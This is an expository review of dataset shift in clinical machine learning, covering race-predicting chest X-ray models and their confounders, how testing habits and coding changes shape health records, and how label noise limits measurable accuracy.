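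The ultrasound result is good evidence that a model can appear to detect race while relying on something else, but weak evidence that X-ray models do this, because the ultrasound videos contained little racial signal. Gichoya and colleagues had also found that their X-ray models predicted race about equally well for men and women and at different ages, which would be odd if the models were mainly using age and sex.

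Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) tried a similar manipulation on chest X-rays in *Not So Black and White*, but changed the test data. At one extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others were women; at the other, the sexes were swapped. The AUROC of a race-prediction model trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR fell from about 0.93 to 0.87. When they varied age instead, it fell to 0.85. They conclude that confounders may be the main source of race prediction. Their results are evidence against this, at least for age and sex, because a model that relied mainly on sex should have failed completely when the sexes were swapped.

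In an earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues predicted race only weakly and also thought other correlations explained the result. Their model predicted insurance type better, with an AUROC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR. But it focused on bone edges and joints, so it may have been estimating age, which is linked to insurance type because Americans generally qualify for public insurance at 65.

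In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) removed that explanation by including only patients under 65 whose X-rays showed no disease or medical devices. Their best model distinguished public from private insurance with an AUROC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. Predictions from age, race and sex together reached only 0.59, and the MIMIC-CXR result barely changed when they trained the model on White patients alone. Covering any one part of the image reduced performance little, as it did when predicting race.

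Insurance is useful here because having private insurance is not an inborn trait, so the signal has to come from how people live, or from how and where they get their chest X-rays. Chen and colleagues lean towards the effects of nutrition, stress and other illness on the body, partly because the result was strongest in a dataset from a single hospital. But one hospital can have several machines and use them in many ways, and the study mixed the two frontal views. Chen and colleagues accept that positioning and exposure remain plausible causes.

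Shen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to put the racial difference into words. They trained a classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, divided equally among White, Asian and Black patients, and it reached about 75% accuracy. They then took the images it classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence and gave those two sets to RadDiff.

For the White set, RadDiff's answers included large hiatal hernias and the exact positions of implanted catheters and breathing tubes. For the Asian set, seven of the top ten answers emphasised that the X-rays looked normal. Shen and colleagues infer that race prediction depends largely on non-biological confounders.

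The experiment does not establish that conclusion, because the classifier may not have used any of the differences that RadDiff listed. To test whether it relied on catheters, Shen and colleagues would have had to remove them from the images and see whether the predictions changed. Gichoya and colleagues' results also count against devices as the main explanation, because the tip of a catheter is too small to show up in a 4 × 4 image.

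RadDiff is also limited by its vocabulary, because the medical models inside it learned from radiologists' descriptions and so produce the terms radiologists use. Even if the classifier had relied entirely on a faint difference in exposure, RadDiff might still have listed hernias and catheters, because both are more common in sicker patients and the two groups probably differed in how sick they were.

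Together, these studies suggest that image acquisition and patterns of care account for part of the signal in chest X-rays and that age and sex account for little of it, but nobody has fully explained the rest.

### Invisible is different from hard to recognise

A model can therefore easily detect a difference between two sets of X-rays that no expert can name. Suppose the share of Asian patients is twice as high at Hospital B as at Hospital A, but each disease is equally common at both. A classifier could tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart with accuracy well above chance. A radiologist comparing them might find nothing to report and reasonably conclude that the two sets do not differ.

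Most people would miss fluid around the lungs on an X-ray, but a radiologist would not, and a captioning model can learn to recognise it from radiologists' reports. That is why medical models improved RadDiff's scores so much. Training on reports does not help with race, or with any other signal missing from them, because the model will not learn to mention it in captions. A program that proposes differences from captions and then ranks them will therefore never propose a difference in that signal.

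Saliency methods, which produce a heat map of the pixels that matter most to a prediction, do not help much either. *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* (Konate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2025) applied eight of them to a race classifier. When the maps could highlight 30% of the image, only one method found areas that were enough to predict race on their own and whose removal misled the model. Even a perfect map would show only a location, and a radiologist would still have to see what was unusual there.

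Software can sometimes make an invisible difference visible by exaggerating it. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from Google, did this in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*:

1. Train a classifier on the medical images.
2. Train an image generator that preserves whatever the classifier responds to.
3. Change one attribute of the generated image at a time, and keep the attributes that change the classifier's prediction most.
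4. Show the before-and-after images to a panel that includes clinicians, engineers and social scientists.

Eye make-up was one of the attributes for a model that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye. It is easy to see, but an eye specialist looking for disease might not think to mention it. Underexposure was an attribute for a model that labelled chest X-rays as abnormal. Lang and colleagues stress that these are hypotheses, not established causes. Even so, they turn a signal nobody can see into something that a person with the right background might explain.

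### What metadata can recover

A difference that clinicians cannot see in an image may be obvious in its metadata, the information stored alongside it, which can include the scanner model, the exposure settings, the view, and the patient's age, sex and race. In the example of the two hospitals, a table of patients by race would quickly show a difference that a radiologist could not find by looking at the images.

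Metadata also let an analyst test an explanation by holding the suspected factor fixed, even without knowing which pixels the model uses. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients on standing X-rays and 30% on bedside ones. If 30% of Hospital A's X-rays are taken at the bedside, its overall false-positive rate is 16%. If 60% of Hospital B's are, its rate is 22%. The six-point gap disappears when the hospitals are compared separately for each type of X-ray, so the shift can be described as Hospital B taking a larger share of its X-rays at the bedside.

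In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models, each with one decision threshold for all patients. They compared false-positive rates between racial groups within each hospital, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was statistically significant in 114 models. That number fell to 102 when they also held the X-ray view constant, and to 88 when they held age constant too. Some of this drop may only reflect smaller groups, which make gaps harder to detect. Even so, view and age explain at most part of the gap in most of these models.

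Analysts can also control only for variables that someone recorded. Of the six chest X-ray collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert include race, and two others don't record the view. Probably no public dataset records how hurried the radiographer was. When the relevant variable is recorded, analysts can sometimes act on it. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

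### Does a diagnostic model use the signal?

Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race. A model trained to find pneumonia does not necessarily use information about race, even if the image contains it. Similarly, a photograph of a deer usually contains enough information to estimate the time of day, but a model can identify the deer without using that information.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied underdiagnosis, in which a model wrongly calls a sick patient healthy. Gichoya and colleagues cite this paper as showing that the error was more common for Black and female patients, and suggest that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, but their own study did not measure diagnostic disparities. Sutariya and Petersen note that the gaps in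 underdiagnosis tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

Sutariya and Petersen tested how much racial information a diagnostic model retains. They trained a model on MIMIC-CXR, froze it, and added a new final layer to predict race from its internal representation of each image. The AUROC for race was 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.62 on CheXpert, far below the 0.9 or more that a model can reach when trained to predict race. They had taken some precautions against bias, so a model built without them might retain more.

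Even the racial information that remains may be incidental. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in a model trained to diagnose a single disease as in a network trained only on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose the disease had apparently added little.

Removing racial information did not reliably make the diagnoses more equal either. When Sutariya and Petersen blanked out everything beyond the area around the lungs, the AUROC for predicting race on CheXpert fell from 0.62 to 0.57. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups stayed at about 0.08, however, and the diagnoses became less accurate overall. Cropping the image to a box around the lungs removed less racial information but narrowed the gap slightly, to 0.07. If the models' use of race were causing the gap, one would expect blanking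 out to narrow it more than cropping.

Some evidence suggests that models use race or sex as a shortcut in diagnosis. Trafton (2024), in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports MIT research in which the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest differences in diagnostic performance between groups. But this is a correlation across models, and something else, such as sensitivity to the view or to exposure, could explain both.

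Lotfinia and colleagues' results fit that second possibility fairly well. Within each hospital, none of their 117 models differed significantly between racial groups in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. But false-positive rates did differ, with a median gap between the highest and lowest groups of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in MIMIC-CXR and 6 in CheXpert. Scores were higher overall in some groups, so a shared threshold produced more false positives in those groups.

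Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the image network with one that had random weights and so had learned nothing about X-rays or race. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the network learning to recognise race. One group's X-rays might score higher because its patients have more lung disease of other kinds, or because more of them were X-rayed in bed. Lotfinia and colleagues do not identify the cause.

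A direct test would be to alter the race-linked signal in an image without changing the signs of disease, then check whether the diagnosis changes. Lang and colleagues' generator does something close to this for attributes it can isolate, such as exposure, but nobody yet knows what to alter for race.

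## How the process of care shapes the medical record

An X-ray shows whatever was in front of the detector, even if nobody can describe it, but coded records and blood tests contain only what staff decided to measure, write down or bill for. As Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data*, the date next to a diabetes code is the date of diagnosis, and the disease began earlier.

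The observation process is the set of decisions that determine which facts enter the record and when. Hospitals differ in these decisions and change them over time, so two datasets can look very different even if the patients are the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in this process clinical presence shift.

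### Identical patients, different data

Suppose Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have sepsis. Doctors at A order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, and they test 80% of the septic patients and 10% of the others. Hospital B tests everyone.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a lactate result | 240 | 1,000 |
| Sepsis among them | 160 (67%) | 200 (20%) |
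| Patients without a result | 760 | 0 |
| Sepsis among them | 40 (5%) | – |

At A, just knowing that a patient has a result raises their estimated risk from 5% to 67%, and a model trained there will probably learn this association. At B, every patient has a result, so having one doesn't help predict risk.

The same test result also implies a different chance of sepsis at A than at B. Suppose lactate is high in 70% of septic patients and 20% of the others, whether or not anyone measures it. A high result then means an 88% chance of sepsis at A and 47% at B, while a normal result means 43% at A and 9% at B. A normal lactate at A is nearly as worrying as a high one at B because the doctors at A had already seen something that concerned them before they ordered the test.

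An analyst who compared only the recorded results would find that high lactates made up 53% of results at A but 30% at B, and that 67% of tested patients had sepsis at A but only 20% at B. This looks like label shift, because the distribution of lactate among septic patients is the same at both hospitals, as is the distribution among non-septic patients. The standard correction would even work here. It divides the odds of sepsis by eight, which turns A's 88% probability of sepsis given a high lactate into B's 47%.

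The analyst would still wrongly report that hospital B's patients are healthier, and a manager might cut the sepsis team, although each hospital has 200 septic patients. In real hospitals the correction would probably work less well, because doctors tend to test the sickest septic patients first.

### A formal definition

The usual definitions of shift use X for whatever inputs the model receives. Jeanselme and colleagues separate the patient from the record:

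- X is the patient's true covariates, meaning everything staff could have measured.
- O is a list of ones and zeros that marks which covariates they did measure.
- E is the time since the last encounter.
- X* is the part of X that reaches the record.

E matters because staff may test less often when they think a patient is improving, as Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues (2022) note in *DeepJoint*, an earlier version of the work. In a pure clinical presence shift, the joint distribution of O and E changes while the patients, and the relation of their condition to the outcome, do not:

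$$q(O,E)\ \text{changes};\qquad q(X)\ \text{and}\ q(Y\mid X,O,E)\ \text{stay fixed}$$

The model never receives X. It receives X*, and both q(X*) and q(Y|X*) change, so in the record the shift looks like covariate shift and concept shift at once. The lactate example shows how. Leave out E, and let Y be sepsis and x a high lactate. Bayes' rule gives the risk for a patient whose record contains that result:

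$$P(Y\mid X^*=x)=P(Y\mid X=x)\times\frac{P(O=1\mid Y,\,X=x)}{P(O=1\mid X=x)}$$

The fraction is the rate at which staff test septic patients who have a high lactate, divided by the rate at which they test all patients who have a high lactate. At B both rates are 100%, so the fraction is 1 and the risk is 47%. At A they are 80% and 43%, which raises the risk to 88%.

If X contained only lactate, q(Y|X,O,E) would not stay fixed in this example, because a test order at A gives information about sepsis that the lactate value does not. It stays fixed only if X includes everything the doctors reacted to, such as confusion, mottled skin or a worried relative's account. Much of that never reaches the record, so an analyst with only the data can't tell a change in ordering habits from a change in the disease, but a nurse who works on the ward probably can.

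### How much a test's timing reveals

Agniel and colleagues measured how much information the observation process carries. Using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, they compared how well the result and the timing of each of 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and, where there were two tests, the gap between them.

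Among patients with a normal white-cell count at 4 am, 85% were alive three years later, compared with 93% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91% of those with a high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test ordered at 4 am suggests serious illness, and a normal result doesn't outweigh that. Similarly, 79% of patients with a normal count less than a day after a previous test survived, compared with at least 95% of those with an abnormal count after a gap of a year or more.

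After adjustment for age, sex and race, whether a test was ordered was associated with whether the patient survived for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). An order usually predicted death, but for 22 tests it predicted survival. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which healthy people have at routine check-ups. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of these (68%) the timing did better than the result.

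Lactate and troponin, a marker of heart damage, were among the exceptions. For each, the test result predicted survival better than the timing of the test, and combining result and timing worked best. Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models with one kind of test at a time, so timing would probably add less to a model that already had a patient's diagnoses and drugs. Part of the effect may be biological, since some blood values vary naturally over the day.

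The amount of data in a patient's record also reflects how sick they are. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those whom anaesthetists had rated as severely ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore over-represent sick patients.

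### Weekdays and weekends

Agniel and colleagues pooled data from their two hospitals, so their study shows that testing habits carry information but not how a change in those habits affects a model. Jeanselme and colleagues tested that effect with 31,692 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital. The public version of the data hides the dates but keeps the day of the week, so they treated the weekend as a natural experiment.

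In their first 24 hours, patients who arrived at the weekend had fewer of some tests, such as glucose (2.5 per patient, against 3.3 on weekdays), and slightly more of others, such as calcium (1.7 against 1.5). The models used 21 laboratory tests from those 24 hours to predict later survival. Jeanselme and colleagues scored the models with the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly predicts which patient dies sooner.

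When they ignored the day of admission and split the patients at random, adding the number of tests to a model that used only the latest results improved the C-index from 0.720 to 0.748. They then trained each type of model twice, once on weekday patients and once on an equal number of weekend patients, and tested both versions on the same weekend patients. A smaller gap in performance between the two versions means the model transfers better. They also tested both versions on weekday patients.

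| Model | How it treats the testing pattern | C-index, weekday model on weekend patients | Gap on weekend patients | Gap on weekday patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | Uses it and learns to predict it | 0.703 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Feature | Uses missing tests and time gaps | 0.697 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Count | Uses the number of each test | 0.687 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| GRU-D | Lets old information fade with time | 0.672 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
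| Ignore | Discards it | 0.674 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Resample | Discards it by averaging over each hour | 0.669 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| Last | Uses only the latest results | 0.666 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

DeepJoint uses one network to summarise the patient's tests so far. Three other networks use that summary to predict when staff will next test the patient, which tests they will run and how long the patient will survive. Training on all three tasks forces the summary to represent the staff's behaviour as well as the patient's health.

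Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the observation process makes models less accurate and less transferable. Their evidence on accuracy is fairly good, but their evidence on transfer is mixed. Most of the gaps on weekend patients are within about one standard deviation of each other. On weekday patients, Ignore had the largest gap, but Resample, which also discards the timing, tied for the smallest. The two groups also differed in more than their testing, since 15.2% of weekend patients died, compared with 12.7% of weekday patients. The mathematical argument for DeepJoint covers only tiny changes in the data, and Jeanselme and colleagues accept that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small.

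Even so, the experiment casts doubt on the common precaution of dropping all information about testing so that a model will work elsewhere. That precaution would fail in the lactate example. A model trained at A on lactate values alone would still learn that a high result means an 88% risk, because the doctors had already chosen which patients to test.

### Causes that clinicians can name

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) list practical causes of shift, with evidence for each in a supplement. They group the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The last column below is an inference about who would usually hear of each change first.

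| Group | What changed | What happened | Who would probably know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Scanner | A hip-fracture model relied on the scanner's make and model, and did worse once researchers matched patients on such details | Radiographers |
| Technology | Records software | A model of deaths in intensive care suddenly deteriorated when the hospital changed systems, because the new one stored identical measurements differently | IT staff |
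| Population and setting | Type of hospital | An arthritis model's AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital | Clinicians at either site |
| Population and setting | New disease | Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu pandemic | Public-health doctors |
| Behaviour | Payment rules | Diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, almost overnight, after US authorities introduced new codes and payment groups | Billing staff |
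| Behaviour | Patients' worries | More people sought genetic testing for breast cancer after publicity about Angelina Jolie | Clinic staff |
| Behaviour | Skin marking | A melanoma model's specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin around the mole | Dermatologists |
| Behaviour | Definitions | A new psychiatric manual merged Asperger syndrome into autism spectrum disorder | Psychiatrists |

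In the payment example, the reported death rate among patients with sepsis fell as diagnoses of sepsis became more common, probably because hospitals had started to apply the code to milder cases. Without knowing about the change in coding, an analyst could mistake the lower death rate for evidence of better treatment.

Almost every cause in the table has a date, and somebody knew about it at the time, but few would appear as a column in the dataset. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals set up a committee to oversee their AI systems, and that the committee make it easy for frontline staff to report changes. Their list shows that these causes occur, but not how common each one is. The supplement also misreports a result from Agniel and colleagues. It says that a test's timing mattered more than its result for up to 86% of tests, but they reported 68%. The 86% is the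 share of tests whose presence in the record was associated with survival.

### A more sensitive blood test

Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks. Newer, high-sensitivity tests detect much smaller amounts. *High-Sensitivity Troponin T Testing* (Zachoval, Dolscheid-Pommerich and colleagues, 2020) compared the seven months before the university hospital in Bonn switched to a high-sensitivity test with a seven-month period afterwards, excluding patients with the type of heart attack most obvious on a heart trace.

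| | Old test (9,065 cases) | New test (8,960 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 61 | 61 |
| Male | 55% | 55% |
| Died in hospital | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Troponin too low to detect | 76.9% | 15.6% |
| Abnormal troponin | 20.1% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis code for a heart attack | 10.1% | 6.2% |

After the switch to the new test, abnormal results more than doubled while coded heart attacks fell by almost 40%. There had been roughly one coded heart attack for every two abnormal results, and now there was one for every seven or eight. Someone who didn't know about the new test would have to explain why many more patients had heart damage, but few of them had heart attacks and no more of them died.

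Laboratory staff could have explained the first part briefly. The new test measured a different form of troponin in a different unit, with a cut-off of 14 nanograms per litre instead of 0.05 nanograms per millilitre. If nobody had converted the units, a model with a cut-off of 0.05 would have treated every detectable result (84% of cases) as abnormal.

Interpreting the extra abnormal results requires a clinician. *Challenges in high-sensitive troponin assay interpretation for intensive therapy* (Vaz, Guimaraes and Dutra, 2019) lists many causes of raised troponin besides heart attacks, including kidney failure, stroke, hard exercise and sepsis. In one study it describes, a high-sensitivity test detected troponin in every patient with early severe sepsis, whereas an older test was positive in 60%. A sepsis model trained on the older test would therefore misinterpret results from the new one.

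The fall in coded heart attacks is harder to explain. Zachoval and colleagues had expected a rise, and neither the hospital's procedures nor the national coding rules had changed. They suspect that doctors began to take abnormal results less seriously. They also note that the German coding system had no code for a type 2 heart attack, in which another illness starves the heart of oxygen. They did not recheck the diagnoses, so their explanation remains a guess.

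Elsewhere the same kind of switch had the opposite effect. In *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, a trial with 48,282 patients, researchers ran an older and a newer test on the same blood. For about 17% of the patients with heart damage, only the newer test gave an abnormal result. *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin and the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* reports that such a switch in a trial increased diagnoses of ordinary (type 1) heart attacks by 11% and of type 2 by 22%. So even an analyst who knows that a hospital has changed its troponin test can't predict whether heart attack labels will become more or less common without knowing how its doctors use and code the result.

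Running the old and new tests on the same blood is about the best way to describe a shift in measurement, because the patients cannot differ. Hospitals rarely have such data, though, and someone has to know about the switch in advance to collect them.

### The sepsis alert in April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious. They attribute them to a change in patients' demographic characteristics, and add that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The first change would be covariate shift and the second would be concept shift.

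*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares a typical day three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with one three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as the hospitals cancelled planned operations. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of that rise can be explained without a change in anyone's health. Patients who come in for planned surgery are mostly well, so when they stay at home, the remaining patients are sicker on average. But their absence can't explain all of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 daily alerts among the remaining patients would have raised the share only to 14%. The number of alerts actually rose to 1,363 a day, so the patients who were there must also have triggered more of them.

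The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Severe COVID-19 can damage organs in much the same way as bacterial sepsis, so some alerts may have correctly flagged patients in danger but prompted the wrong treatment, since many hospitals respond to a sepsis alert as if the infection were bacterial. Accuracy figures alone would not be enough to judge the alerts, because they would depend on whether the label included viral sepsis.

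The nurses could report the problem without a statistical test because they were answering the alerts and could see who the patients were.

### When a code changes its meaning

Hospitals store diagnoses and procedures as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In 2015, US hospitals moved from its ninth version, with about 13,000 codes, to its tenth, with about 68,000. Codes in the two versions do not match one to one. In *Dataset Shift*, an MIT course lecture, Sontag illustrates the wider problem with "dropsy", an old diagnosis. Modern sources variously equate it with heart failure, swelling under the skin and a liver disorder, so no formula can turn an old record of dropsy into a single modern code.

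Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, looked for the effect of the ICD switch in 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They first tried to remove the effect by merging both versions' codes into broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They then trained a separate model on each year's data to predict deaths in hospital, and tested each model on all the other years.

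The years still fell into two groups, before and after the switch to ICD-10, and models generally did better on years from the group they were trained on. Circulatory disease and hormonal and metabolic disease became less common in the records, while the chapter for symptoms and abnormal findings not classified elsewhere grew. The relation between some chapters and death also changed, but the death rate remained stable. In standard terms, this is covariate shift and concept shift without label shift. That description is correct, but it would not help someone who had never heard of ICD-10, who might well mistake the coding change for a real decline in heart disease and a real rise in unexplained symptoms.

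The dates in this study are imprecise because, to protect patients, the public data give only a three-year window for each admission. The year that Fernández-Narro and colleagues assigned could be off by one. They accept that this may have made the break look sharper than it was, although their main conclusions held when they used the three-year windows. The study also covers only one hospital and one break, so some other change at about the same time could have contributed to the break. An analysis of insurance claims for more than 18 million adults, cited by Finlayson and colleagues, gives better evidence on timing. When the new codes came in, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories instantly rose or fell by at least 20%, which is too sudden to reflect a change in disease itself.

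### Treatment changes the outcome

Staff try to change a patient's condition as well as record it. When treatment prevents the outcome a model correctly warned about, the warning can look like a mistake.

Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients who each have a 40% chance of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Nurses respond with early antibiotics, which prevent half the cases, so 20 patients go into shock instead of 40. In the data, the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If treatment lowered the flagged patients' risk to that of everyone else, the flag's AUROC would fall to 0.5, the same as random guessing, even though the model had helped nurses prevent many cases of shock.

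Retraining can then make things worse. A model trained on the new records learns that patients like these have a 20% risk, because nurses treated the patients in those records early. If 20% is below the alert threshold, the nurses receive no warning, fewer patients get early antibiotics, and the risk rises back towards 40%.

A new treatment has this effect even when no model prompts its use. The supplement cites a study of cardiovascular risk predictions in England that became less accurate over the years, most likely because more people were taking statins, which changed how patients' characteristics related to later heart disease by helping to prevent it. A doctor would see the connection at once, but an analyst whose dataset didn't record statin use would see only that the old predictions no longer fitted.

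A model can also change its own inputs. If an alert prompts a nurse to order lactate, more patients will have a lactate result, and Hospital A's records will gradually come to resemble Hospital B's. Jeanselme and colleagues warn that adopting prediction models can alter the observation process in this way. Finlayson and colleagues describe a similar problem with order sets, which are bundles of tests that staff request with one click. If a model gives patients a higher risk score when a particular test is ordered, adding that test to a routine bundle will raise the scores of patients who are well.

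It is unclear how large these effects are for sepsis alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* noted in 2021 that no early-warning system for sepsis had reliably improved patients' outcomes. If an alert doesn't change outcomes, it can't distort them in the data, although it may still change which tests staff order. To separate the effect on outcomes from the effect on testing, a hospital would need to record which alerts staff saw and what they did next.

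### What is different about a photograph

Photographs have an observation process too, since people photograph deer more often than empty fields. But every pixel in a photograph has a value, whatever the photographer believes the animal to be. In a table of blood tests, missing values are normal, and which ones are missing depends on the doctor's guess about what the model is supposed to predict. Taking a photograph also doesn't change which animal is in it, whereas a high lactate result may lead to treatment that prevents the outcome.

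Medical scans fall between natural images and medical records. Every pixel has a value, but a doctor decided that the patient needed the scan, and the patient's condition may have determined whether they were standing or in bed for it.

Everyday text is more like a medical record, because people choose what to write about, but most readers already understand that choice. They know, for example, that hotel guests are more likely to write a review after a terrible stay. Few people outside a hospital know that a normal white-cell count at four in the morning can be a cause for worry, because ordering the test at that hour suggests that staff were concerned about the patient.

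## Why the lowest achievable error is hard to measure in clinical data

Doctors' testing habits affect how accurate a model can possibly be, as well as what it learns. The Bayes error puts a number on this limit. Write η(x) for the probability of the outcome among patients whose record is x:

$$\eta(x) = P(Y=1\mid X=x)$$

The best possible model predicts sepsis whenever η(x) is above one half. Among patients with an 80% risk it predicts sepsis and is wrong about 20% of them. Among patients with a 10% risk it predicts no sepsis and is wrong about 10%. Its error for each kind of patient is the smaller of the two probabilities, and the Bayes error is the average over all patients:

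$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\{\eta(X),\,1-\eta(X)\}\right]$$

The two hospitals in the lactate example have different Bayes errors for the same patients when the lactate field is a model's only input. At Hospital B, even patients with a high result have only a 47% risk of sepsis, so the best model never predicts it. The model misses all 200 septic patients among the 1,000, a Bayes error of 20%. At Hospital A, the best model predicts sepsis for the 128 patients with a high result and is wrong about 16 of them. It also misses 48 septic patients with a normal result and 40 with no result, for a total of 104 errors, or 10.4%. The error is lower at A because its records also contain some information about the doctors' suspicions.

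The Bayes error for predicting sepsis therefore depends on the inputs and labels used, and several features of clinical data raise it.

| Source of error | Example in sepsis prediction | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | A nurse notices that the patient is confused but doesn't record it | Recording it |
| Measurement error | A blood sample waits too long before analysis, so lactate reads high | Faster handling or a repeat test |
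| Wrong or disputed label | The patient had sepsis, but the chart mentions only pneumonia | A review of the chart |
| Chance | Of two patients in the same condition, one picks up a new infection | Nothing known in advance |

The first and last rows are not clearly distinct. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) treat noise in the outcome as the effect of unobserved variables, so an outcome that looks random now may become predictable once someone measures the right variables.

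Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, say that natural images tend to have a lower Bayes error than medical ones, because even medical technologists can disagree about the correct label. They cite only one study for this. Clinical predictions are also likely to have a higher Bayes error because they concern events that haven't happened yet, such as the onset of sepsis, whereas the label on a photograph of a deer describes something already in the picture.

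### Recorded labels and true conditions

The model with the lowest possible error against the recorded labels may not have the lowest possible error against patients' true conditions. *Validation of a software application using electronic health records* cites a study in which 4.1% of hospital patients had sepsis according to a review of their records, but only 1.0% according to their diagnosis codes. If every coded case was real, a model that detected true sepsis perfectly would disagree with the codes for 3.1% of patients, while a model that never predicted sepsis would disagree for only 1.0%.

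Much of the gap between sepsis cases and sepsis codes arises before a coder opens the chart. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* reports a review of 10,334 charts that found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis under an older definition. Doctors had named sepsis in the chart for 88.9% of the cases that received a sepsis code, but for only 29% of those that didn't. Laboratory tests had proved an infection in 64% of the coded cases and 52% of the uncoded ones. A model trained on the codes would therefore partly learn in which septic patients doctors tend to name the condition.

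*Sepsis in silico* adds that coders may miss a case when the doctor writes "SIRS", a term for body-wide inflammation, or mentions only the infection. Specialties also apply different criteria, so the meaning of a sepsis code can vary between institutions and over time.

Reviewing charts does not always produce a true label either. *Exposure to autoimmune disorders is associated with increased Alzheimer's disease risk* checked the billing codes of 50 people against their clinical notes. Among the 40 people whose notes were clear, 82% of those with an Alzheimer's code had the disease. The other ten had dementia, but their notes left its type unclear. The share of correct Alzheimer's codes ranges from 60% to 90%, depending on how these ten are counted.

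Chest X-ray labels have similar problems. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists judged 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR (Boston) and CheXpert (Stanford). They agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. For images labelled as pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15% to 45%.

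Software created these labels by searching the radiologists' original reports, and it sometimes took a phrase like "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" as a sign of pneumonia. At least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and for 64 of those the original report supported the radiologist. Better software could correct most of these errors without anyone looking at the images again. Rafferty and Rajan chose equal numbers of images for six labels, which over-represents rare diagnoses, so their results do not mean that half of all the labels in these collections are wrong.

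Language models can now extract labels from reports, but their mistakes limit how accurate a diagnostic model can appear. If a language model mislabels 5% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it, a perfect diagnostic model would have a measured error of 5%. Its measured sensitivity, the share of labelled cases it catches, would be 95% if half of the patients have the disease, but only 68% if one in ten does, because about a third of the labelled cases would then be healthy people. The simulations in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) also show that the distortion depends strongly on how common the disease is, and that measured sensitivity tends to fall below the true value.

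### Disagreement between experts

A label can be wrong, or it can be one of several defensible answers. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between experts, which often reflects real uncertainty about a case, from the search for mislabelled images, which assumes that each image has one correct label. Both kinds of label raise the Bayes error measured against the recorded labels, although only the wrong ones can be corrected.

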